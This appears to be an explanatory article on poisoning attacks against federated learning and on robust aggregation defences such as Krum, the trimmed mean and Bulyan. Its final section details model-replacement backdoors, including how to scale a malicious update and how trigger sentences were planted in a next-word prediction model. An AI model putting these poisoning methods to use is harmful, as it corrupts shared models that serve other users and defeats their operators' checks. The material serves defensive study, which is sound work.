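# Defending federated learning against poisoning, and why targeted attacks are harder to stop

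## How federated learning works and how a participant can poison it

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would make good training material for a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) report in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that Google trains parts of its Gboard keyboard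 this way and that Apple uses the method for its QuickType keyboard and the classifier behind "Hey Siri".

A client can poison the shared model by sending the server an update meant to damage it or to plant a particular error in it. Researchers have proposed defences since 2017, and others have broken many of them.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced together with the name of the field. It was still the most used way of combining updates when Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. Training runs in rounds, and each round has five steps:

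1. The server picks a random set of clients from those available. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model.
3. Each of them trains the model on its own data, usually by several passes of gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) in small steps so as to reduce its errors.
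4. The clients send their updates, and the server combines them.
5. The server adds the combined update to the shared model.

Write $w_t$ for the weights of the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of chosen clients, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$, and $\Delta_k$ for that client's update. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}.$$

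The factor $\eta$ is a step size that the server sets. When $\eta = 1$, the new model is the mean of the returned models, each weighted by the size of its client's dataset.

FedAvg depends on averaging networks that started from the same weights, so every round begins with all the chosen clients downloading the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting weights on two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it made much smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone.

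The weights $n_k$ are themselves a small weakness because the server cannot count a client's examples. A malicious client can gain influence over the mean by claiming a larger dataset than it has, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

### Many phones or a few institutions

Federated learning has two main settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records for legal or commercial reasons. There may be as few as two clients, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, give a hundred as the usual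 upper end.

A given phone will probably take part in training a model at most once, and the server generally has no lasting identifier for it, so the server cannot build a record of its behaviour. Five per cent or more of the phones in a round may also drop out before reporting. A hospital, by contrast, has a known identity and takes part in most rounds. That makes it easier to hold to account, but a malicious hospital can interfere in nearly every round. Its share of the mean is also large, since one of ten equally weighted clients has a tenth of the total weight, compared with a thousandth for one of a thousand.

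### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed so that the server never receives the training data, which rules out the usual precautions against bad data, since they begin with inspecting it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that federated systems also do not normally check whether a client carried out the training it was asked to do. In some deployments the server cannot see individual updates either, because a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only their sum.

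Even when the server can see the updates, it still has to interpret them, and honest clients send dissimilar updates because their data differ. This is called heterogeneity, and such data are called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Client $i$ draws its examples, each an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, from its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$, and these distributions can differ in several ways. The inputs may differ while the rule linking input to answer stays the same, as when people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. The answers may occur in different proportions, as when phones in Australia hold more pictures of kangaroos. The same label may cover things that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. The same input may have different correct answers, as when the most likely next word in a sentence depends on the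 region. Some clients also hold far more data than others.

An unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest person with unusual handwriting. If the server discards every update far from the average, it loses the honest person's contribution too, and the model will serve that person worse. Testing each returned model on ordinary examples does not reliably distinguish the two either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that honest local models tend to overfit their small datasets and score poorly on their own, and that only the average is accurate.

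### Kinds of poisoning

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's overall performance or stop it from learning at all. Theorists usually study its worst form, which involves Byzantine clients, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks. These clients may send anything and may collude with each other.

Targeted poisoning aims to make the model produce chosen errors on chosen inputs while it works normally on all others. Most of the research concerns backdoors, where the error appears whenever the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. An artificial trigger is something the attacker adds to the input, such as a white square in the corner of an image. A natural trigger, also called a semantic trigger, is a feature that some inputs already have. For example, a backdoored model might classify all green cars as birds, or suggest a particular restaurant after a user types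 "my favorite restaurant is".

With an artificial trigger, the attacker has to alter the input again when the model is in use, which limits the backdoor's usefulness. A natural trigger works without any further action. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor would make every car that runs the model misread the ordinary advertisement, so the attacker would not have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. Edge-case backdoors are a further class, triggered by natural inputs so rare that honest clients hardly ever hold an example.

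Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between targeted and untargeted poisoning. An attack that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients has features of both, and a backdoor whose trigger appears in every test input is in effect an untargeted attack.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for instance by changing labels, and the client then trains on that data as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker directly chooses the update that the client returns. A model poisoner could send any update that corrupted data would produce, so a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against corrupted data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal statement of this. Data poisoning may still matter more in some deployments, because tampering with what a device records can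 be easier than taking over its training software, and an attacker might manage it on many more clients.

### Measuring an attack

Untargeted poisoning shows up in main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. For targeted poisoning a second measure is necessary, the attack success rate: the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. For a trigger $g$ and an attacker's answer $y^*$ it is

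$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right],$$

where $f$ is the model and $x \oplus g$ is the test input $x$ with the trigger added. The condition $y \neq y^*$ leaves out inputs whose correct answer is already $y^*$, since these would count as successes without any attack.

A successful backdoor barely changes main-task accuracy. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes ten green cars. If the poisoned model labels all ten as birds and is otherwise unchanged, the attack success rate is 100 per cent, but main-task accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than many training runs vary by chance. With an artificial trigger, accuracy can stay the same because no image in an ordinary test set has the white square.

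This is also what the attacker is trying to achieve. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write the aim as a sum of two losses (a loss is a number that grows with the model's errors), one over ordinary examples $d$ and one over the backdoor examples $b$, which carry the attacker's answers as their labels:

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in d} L_w(x,y) + \sum_{(x',y')\in b} L_w(x',y').$$

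The attacker benefits from the first sum because an operator who notices a drop in accuracy will not release the model, and a backdoor in an unreleased model is useless. Large networks seem able to do well on both sums at once, and one conjecture is that backdoors use capacity the main task doesn't need. The operator can measure main-task accuracy on any decent test set, but can measure the attack success rate only if he knows the trigger.

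### What the attacker knows and how many clients he controls

An attacker who has taken over a client controls its data, its training procedure and the update it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. He also has the shared model, since the server sends it to every client it picks. Studies differ in what else they assume he knows. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, grade attackers by whether their knowledge is null, partial or complete. Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker at the complete end of this scale, who knows the aggregation rule (the function by which the server turns many updates into one) and its settings, and reads every honest update before he sends his own. Few real attackers could do that. The reason for assuming such an attacker, as in cryptography, is that a defence that survives him also survives weaker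 ones.

Attackers may collude, either by coordinating their updates within a round or by passing information to clients that take part later. One person can also control all the colluding clients by registering many false ones, which is called a Sybil attack. The server has trouble telling these from real clients because it cannot inspect their data. Nearly all defences assume a limit on the number of malicious clients, most often fewer than half, which allows at most nine out of 20.

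The limit on malicious clients can refer to all clients or to those in one round, and the two are easily confused. If the server samples clients at random without replacement, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution with mean $\epsilon m$, where $\epsilon$ is the malicious share of all clients and $m$ is the number of clients per round. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) take ten million phones with 100 to 1,000 per round as a realistic case. If one phone in a thousand is malicious, the attacker has 10,000 phones, but about nine rounds in ten will contain none of them when the server picks 100 per round.

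When the server samples only a few clients per round, malicious clients can by chance make up half the sample or more, even if most clients overall are honest. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. Malicious clients will then make up at least half the sample in about one round in 40, or about 25 rounds in a training run of 1,000.

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together and found that most report how many clients are malicious but not how many of them took part in each round. Some studies force every attacker into every round and others sample at random, so their success rates are not comparable. In the review's own experiments, replacing a single attacker with several using the same trigger raised the attack success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending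 on the configuration. Researchers also disagree about what share of compromised clients is plausible. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that the literature on poisoning routinely assumes percentages that would not occur in real deployments.

### Ten clients and one number

Even one malicious client is enough to defeat a plain mean. Suppose the model has a single weight and ten clients with equal amounts of data each send one number, the change they propose. Nine are honest and send

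0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2,

which add up to 9. The tenth sends −100. The mean is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so the weight moves nine units down although every honest client wanted it to go up by about one. The attacker can also choose where it lands. If he sends $x$ the mean is $(9 + x)/10$, and to make it equal any value $a$ he sends $10a - 9$. More honest clients would not help, since he would only need a larger number.

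Anyone looking at the ten numbers would throw out −100. But if the tenth client sends 0.7, nobody can tell whether it is malicious or has slightly unusual data, and the mean still moves a little, to 0.97. A real update is a long list of such numbers, with more than 1.6 million for one of the small image networks that McMahan and colleagues trained. A backdoor may need only modest changes spread across that list. The server can't check the updates against the data they came from, which limits what it can guarantee about the model.

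## Averaging rules that tolerate a corrupted minority (2017–2018)

A single client can move a plain mean anywhere, and changing the clients' weights in the mean does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). Write $n$ for the number of clients that send an update in a round, $f$ for the number of Byzantine clients among them, and $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ for the updates, each a list of $d$ numbers. A linear rule outputs

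$$F = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \Delta_i$$

with fixed weights $\lambda_i$, none of them zero. FedAvg is the case where $\lambda_i$ is the client's share of the training examples. Suppose client $n$ is malicious and wants the output to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big),$$

the honest terms cancel, and $F = U$. To hit $U$ exactly the attacker has to know the other updates, but without them he can still drown them out with a very long vector. The server could defend itself by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero if it knew which client to exclude.

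The server therefore needs a non-linear rule. Robust aggregation rules are designed to produce a result near the mean of the honest updates even when a minority of the updates are arbitrary. Most of the early theory concerns a simpler kind of training than FedAvg. In this simpler training, each client sends the gradient of its loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and the server takes one step in the opposite direction. A FedAvg client that trains for only one step sends a scaled gradient, so the server can apply the same rules to FedAvg updates. The theorems are harder to extend to FedAvg because its clients take many steps between rounds.

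### Krum and Multi-Krum

One rule selects the update closest to all the others, measured by the sum of squared distances. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule withstands one Byzantine client but not two. The sum is smallest at the mean of all the updates, so all but one of the colluding clients can send distant vectors that pull the mean far away. The last one sends a vector at the displaced mean, which the server then selects.

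The server could instead examine every group of $n - f$ updates and keep the most tightly packed one. This is safer, but if 40 of 100 clients may be Byzantine, there are more than $10^{28}$ groups.

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in a rule they called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. For each update the server finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, a set $N_i$, and computes the score

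$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2.$$

It outputs the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Distant vectors no longer affect the result because they are not in any honest update's neighbourhood.

The number $n - f - 2$ comes from the proof and leaves $f + 1$ other updates outside each neighbourhood. At most $f$ updates are Byzantine, so at least one update outside an honest client's neighbourhood is honest, and any Byzantine update inside the neighbourhood is no farther away than that honest one. Honest scores therefore stay low however extreme the attackers' updates are. A Byzantine update can be selected only if its score is as low as the honest ones. Its neighbourhood also includes honest updates, so it must lie close to the honest group.

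The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$. With 20 clients this allows eight attackers, which is why Fenaux and colleagues used at most eight in their experiments of that size. Requiring only an honest majority would have allowed nine. The server's work grows as $n^2(d + \log n)$ because it compares every pair of updates. For 100 clients, it computes 4,950 distances, each over all the model's weights.

Krum outputs a single client's update and discards the rest, so the result carries all the noise of one client's data, and an honest client whose data are unusual is rarely selected. Multi-Krum discards less by averaging $m$ updates. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a version in which the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and repeats until it has $m$ winners, which multiplies the computation by $m$. They also suggested computing the scores once and averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores,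 but they left open whether this is safe. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum anyway. Nine years later, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that the one-pass version is robust.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Other rules treat each coordinate, meaning each of the $d$ numbers in an update, separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the $n$ numbers that the clients propose for a weight:

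$$F_j = \mathrm{median}(\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j}), \qquad j = 1, \dots, d.$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts those $n$ numbers, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value in coordinate $j$, then

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} \Delta_{(i),j}.$$

Both rules tolerate any number of attackers below half, provided that $b \ge f$ for the trimmed mean. If a Byzantine value remains after trimming, the server has dropped at least $f$ larger values. At most $f - 1$ of those can be Byzantine, because the remaining value is itself one of the $f$ Byzantine values, so at least one honest value is larger. By the same argument, at least one honest value is smaller. Every value in the average therefore lies within the range of the honest values. Both rules also need little computation, since the server sorts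 $n$ numbers for each of the $d$ weights and the work grows as $dn \log n$.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules lose. Let every client hold $s$ examples drawn from the same distribution, and let $\alpha = f/n$ be the Byzantine share. They measured the error as the distance between the learned weights and the best possible weights. For a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), it is of the order

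$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

for the trimmed mean, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $d$. The median has an additional term $1/s$, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the two terms shown.

Adding clients shrinks the second term, which is ordinary sampling error, but not the first, which is the attackers' contribution. With 1,000 clients holding 100 examples each, and a tenth of the clients Byzantine, the first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.003. With 10,000 clients, the second falls to 0.001 but the first is still 0.01. The first term falls only if each client has more data, because honest clients then agree more closely and false values can shift the result less.

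To use the trimmed mean, the server needs an upper bound on the number of attackers so that it can set $b$, but it does not need this bound to use the median. If the bound is too high, the trimmed mean discards honest data. The theorem for the median also assumes only that the honest gradients have bounded variance and are not too lopsided, whereas the theorem for the trimmed mean assumes that extreme values are exponentially rare.

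Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They divided the 60,000 training images at random among 40 machines and corrupted two of the machines by replacing every label $y$ with $9 - y$, so that a 0 became a 9. The corrupted machines then trained as instructed. A linear classifier reached 88.0 per cent accuracy with no corrupted machines and 76.8 per cent when the server averaged the gradients of all 40. With the median it reached 87.2 per cent and with the trimmed mean 86.9 per cent. Corrupting five per cent of the machines lowered accuracy under the plain mean by 11 points, even though those machines sent no extreme values. The random division favours the robust rules, however, because it makes the honest machines' data much more alike than the data held by real phones or hospitals.

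### The geometric median

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used a median that treats each update as a single point in $d$ dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates:

$$F = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z - \Delta_i \rVert.$$

If the distances were squared, the minimum would be the ordinary mean, which a remote point pulls in proportion to its distance. Without the square, every point pulls equally hard, and an attacker gains almost nothing by moving farther away. Suppose that all but a share $\alpha$ of the updates lie within a distance $r$ of some centre, with $\alpha < 1/2$. The geometric median then lies within

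$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, r$$

of that centre, wherever the others are. The factor is about 2.7 when a fifth of the updates are bad, 6 when two fifths are, and 11 at 45 per cent.

Chen and colleagues divided the clients into $k$ batches, averaged the updates within each batch, and took the geometric median of the batch means rather than of the individual updates. An attacker can corrupt only its own batch, so $f$ attackers corrupt at most $f$ batches, and $k$ has to be slightly more than $2f$. With one batch the method is the plain mean, and with one client per batch it is the geometric median of all the updates. Using more batches tolerates more attackers but averages away less of the noise in honest updates. With $N$ total examples, the error is of the order $\sqrt{df/N}$, compared with $\sqrt{d/N}$ when there are no attackers, so nine attackers roughly triple it. Chen and colleagues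 thought that a better analysis might remove the factor of $\sqrt{f}$.

The geometric median has no closed formula, and the server has to approximate it. For the version with batches, Chen and colleagues give a cost that grows as $nd + fd\log^3 N$. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built their method, RFA, on a classical procedure that starts from a guess $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted mean,

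$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i w_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\max(\varepsilon, \lVert v - w_i\rVert)},$$

where $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $\alpha_i$ is its usual weight, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Clients far from the current guess count for less in the next one.

Each step is only a weighted mean, so the server can compute it through secure aggregation without seeing any individual model, whereas Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need the individual updates. Pillutla and colleagues report that the method requires three times the communication of FedAvg. The server needs no estimate of the number of attackers, and corrupted models may carry up to half the total weight. However, clients must follow the aggregation protocol honestly, because each computes its own $\beta_i$. Pillutla and colleagues state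 that no method built from secure averages can withstand a fully Byzantine client, which may lie in this step too.

### Five updates worked by hand

Let five clients send updates for a model with two weights, with $f = 1$:

A = (1, 3), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 2), D = (4, 2), E = (−20, 22).

The first four are honest and their mean is (2.5, 2). E is the outlier, and with it the plain mean is (−2, 6).

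Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ nearest updates. Among the honest clients, the squared distances are AB = 5, AC = 5, AD = 10, BC = 2, BD = 5 and CD = 1. A scores 5 + 5 = 10, B scores 2 + 5 = 7, C scores 1 + 2 = 3 and D scores 1 + 5 = 6. The two updates nearest to E are A, at 802, and B, at 925, so E scores 1,727. Krum outputs C, which has the lowest score. Multi-Krum with $m = 4$ drops only E and returns the honest mean exactly.

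The median takes the middle value of each coordinate. The sorted values are −20, 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first coordinate and 1, 2, 2, 3, 22 for the second, so the median is (2, 2), which no client sent. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ drops −20 and 4 from the first list and averages 1, 2 and 3. It drops 1 and 22 from the second list and averages 2, 2 and 3.

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
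|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−2, 6) | 6.02 |
| Krum | (3, 2) | 0.50 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 4$ | (2.5, 2) | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | (2, 2.33) | 0.60 |
| Geometric median | (2.45, 2.11) | 0.12 |

If E sent (−2,000, 2,200) instead, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean would give the same outputs. Small errors remain because Krum returns a single honest client's update rather than the mean, and the trimmed mean drops honest values along with the false ones.

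### A large change in one coordinate, and Bulyan

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described a weakness of Krum that is hard to see in two dimensions. When updates have very many coordinates, small differences between honest clients in each coordinate add up to a large distance. An attacker can match the honest clients in almost every coordinate and, as *Cronus* (2019) summarises the attack, put the whole deviation into one.

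Suppose a model has a million weights and the honest values for each weight have a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2 \times 10^6 \times 0.01^2 = 200$. An update that equals the honest mean in every weight except one, where it is off by 9, has a squared distance of about $100 + 81 = 181$ from an honest update. Krum therefore gives it a better score than the honest updates, even though one of its values is 900 standard deviations from the honest mean. The largest change that can pass this way grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so larger models are more exposed.

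*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) shows that no rule that returns one of the submitted vectors unchanged can withstand corruption that may affect different clients in different coordinates, since every vector may contain a bad value.

Rules that work coordinate by coordinate would reject the 9, but they allow a small error in every coordinate, and these errors add up. For example, an error of 0.001 in each of a million coordinates makes a vector of length 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that this makes the error larger than the best possible rule's by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ when the only assumption is that the variance of the honest gradients is bounded in every direction.

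El Mhamdi and colleagues answered with Bulyan, which filters whole updates first and single coordinates afterwards. *FedGraM* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The server runs Krum, or another robust rule, on the updates, moves the winner to a selected set, and repeats with the remaining updates until it has selected $\theta = n - 2f$ of them.
2. For each coordinate it finds the median of the $\theta$ selected values and averages the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ values nearest to that median.

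In the example above, the malicious update might pass the first step, but the second step leaves out its value in the altered coordinate because that value is far from the median. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) gives the attacker's remaining leeway as on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Bulyan needs many more honest clients than the other rules because it requires $n \ge 4f + 3$. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) explains that this is because every run of Krum must have enough updates to work with, and the selected set must still have an honest majority. With 20 clients, Bulyan tolerates only four attackers. It selects 12 updates, of which at least eight are honest, and averages four values in each coordinate.

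| Rule | Condition | Attackers tolerated among 20 | Server's work | Needs a bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | none may be Byzantine | 0 | $nd$ | no |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 8 | $n^2(d + \log n)$ | yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | $2f < n$ | 9 | $dn \log n$ | no |
| Trimmed mean | $f \le b < n/2$ | 9 | $dn \log n$ | yes |
| Geometric median | $2f < n$ | 9 | repeated weighted means | no |
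| Bulyan with Krum | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 4 | Krum run $n - 2f$ times | yes |

The conditions guarantee only that the attackers' influence is bounded, and with nine attackers among 20 the bound can be very loose. A rule with a higher number in the third column is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### How close a rule can stay to the honest mean

Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by a single number, the smallest $\kappa$ for which

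$$\lVert F - \bar{\Delta}_H \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_H \rVert^2$$

holds for every possible set of updates and every possible set $H$ of $n - f$ honest clients, where $\bar{\Delta}_H$ is the honest mean. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. However good the rule, $\kappa$ cannot be smaller than $f/(n - 2f)$.

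A small example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose 16 of 20 clients send the number 0 and four send 1, and up to four clients are Byzantine. If the 16 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so the rule has to output 0. But the four that sent 1 could be honest, and four of those that sent 0 could be Byzantine. The honest mean is then 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same numbers and still outputs 0, so its squared error is 0.0625 and $\kappa$ must be at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ here. No test of the updates could expose the attackers in this second case, because they sent the most common value. Later attacks exploited this kind of cover.

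The lower limit rises to 2 with eight attackers among 20 clients, and to 4.5 with nine. Existing rules do not reach this limit. For four attackers among 20 clients, Bareilles and colleagues bound Krum's $\kappa$ between about 1.3 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's between about 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages 16 updates. Multi-Krum has the tighter guarantee, but these bounds do not show which rule is better in the worst case. For every robust rule, the permitted error grows with the variance among honest updates, so an attacker can do more when the clients' data differ more.

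### What a convergence guarantee covers

A convergence theorem turns a bound on one round into a statement about the whole of training. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum reaches a region where the gradient of the average loss is small. More exactly, the attackers can no longer be sure of being overruled once

$$\lVert \nabla Q \rVert \le \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

where $Q$ is the average loss, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between one honest client's gradient and the true one, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the number of clients and attackers. For 20 clients and four attackers, $\eta$ is about 9.5, and for eight attackers it is about 28. So the theorem applies only while the true gradient is many times longer than an honest client's typical error. Clients can reduce that error by using more examples in each step. Close to any good solution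 the gradient becomes short, however, and the guarantee ends there. A region where the loss is almost flat need not be near its lowest point, either.

For strongly convex losses, Chen et al. and Yin et al. proved that the learned weights approach the best weights to within the errors given above. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and for non-convex losses Yin et al. proved only a weaker result, that the gradient becomes small at some point during training.

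All these results assume that, in every round, most of the clients whose updates the server combines are honest. They also assume that the honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *A Little Is Enough* observes that all the defences of the time relied on this second assumption. Pillutla and colleagues also relied on it in their proof for RFA, and that proof covers only least-squares problems. Phones and hospitals do not satisfy the assumption, because their data differs from one client to the next. The assumption of bounded variance, which limits how noisy the honest gradients may be, is easier to accept.

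Some of the conditions are far from being met in practice, even when the clients' data are identically distributed. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median requires the number of clients to be at least four times the number of model weights, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. A small image network with 1.6 million weights would need more than six million clients in each round, while real rounds have at most a few thousand. The median may still work well in such a network, as it often does in experiments, but the theorem is not evidence that it will.

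The guarantees also concern an average, since Chen and colleagues minimise the expected loss on a fresh random example, $F(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w; x, y)]$. If a group of inputs has probability $p$ and an attack raises the loss on them by $c$, the average loss rises by only $pc$. A backdoor on rare inputs therefore barely raises the average loss, and one with an artificial trigger need not raise it at all, so a bound on the average loss rules out neither. A bound on the distance between the learned and the best weights restricts the model somewhat more, but a small change in the weights can still change the prediction for an input near the boundary between two classes, and even the best weights may misclassify a rare input.

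## Backdoors by model replacement, and clipping as the first defence (2018–2019)

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that under plain FedAvg one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Their method, model replacement, relies on the weakness of the mean that Blanchard and colleagues had described. The attacker trains a model that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor, then sends an update that makes the server's average equal to this model.

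### Deriving the scaling factor

Let client $a$ be the attacker, $w^*$ his backdoored model and $N = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$ the number of training examples in the round. For the new shared model to be $w^*$, the weighted mean of the updates has to equal $(w^* - w_t)/\eta$. Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with $n_a/N$ as the attacker's weight, then gives the update he must send:

$$\Delta_a = \frac{N}{\eta\, n_a}(w^* - w_t) - \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{k \neq a} n_k \Delta_k.$$

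The second term contains the honest updates, which he doesn't know. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop it, on the grounds that honest updates largely cancel once the shared model is close to convergence. That leaves

$$\Delta_a = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{N}{\eta\, n_a}.$$

With equal datasets and $\eta = 1$, the scaling factor $\beta$ is simply the number of clients in the round.

For example, with ten such clients, a single weight might be 0.50 now and 0.53 in the backdoored model. The attacker sends 10 × 0.03 = 0.30. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.02, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.32/10 = 0.532, close to the target. Without scaling, the attacker would send 0.03 and the weight would become 0.505. Early in training, the honest clients still agree on large changes. If each of them sends 0.2, the scaled attack gives 0.50 + 2.1/10 = 0.71 instead of the 0.53 in the attacker's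 model.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which honest updates did not cancel out, and treats the scaling factor as a value to tune between 1 and the number of clients. The exact value matters less than the derivation suggests. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found high backdoor accuracy with factors well below the calculated one, and factors above it did not break the model. In a test with ten clients, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that factors under ten could introduce a backdoor, but only factors of ten or more made it strong. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that scaling by 5 or 10 raised attack success only slightly over unscaled poisoning and lowered the model's accuracy.

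### The image and word-prediction experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). Only the attacker held any of these images. The attacker scaled its update by 100 because the server averaged ten updates per round and applied only a tenth of the mean.

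The second task was predicting the next word in posts on the forum site Reddit. Each of 83,293 users was one client, and 100 clients took part in each round. The network had ten million weights. The attacker wanted the model to complete a trigger sentence with a word of his choice, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

In both tasks, one attacker in a single round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent without affecting main-task accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues then followed the model through 95 rounds of honest training, and backdoor accuracy declined gradually, at a speed that depended on the backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor lasted better than the green-car one, they thought because green cars were more similar to the honest clients' pictures. Even a poorly chosen phrase such as "like driving Jeep", with a common opening and a fairly rare last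 word, worked for more than 20 rounds. In a longer run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to persist.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each image backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out photographs. The word-prediction results are stronger evidence that the method is general, because the model learned ten different trigger sentences from a single update. The success rate was at least 90 per cent for each sentence, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

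An attacker with several clients has more chances to be selected and can renew the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with one per cent of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent. For word prediction, eight of about 80,000 clients were enough to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. It is unclear how many clients data poisoning needed to match this, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the figure once as 400 and once as 2.5 per cent, which would be 2,000. Data poisoning was much weaker on either figure, because averaging dilutes an unscaled update.

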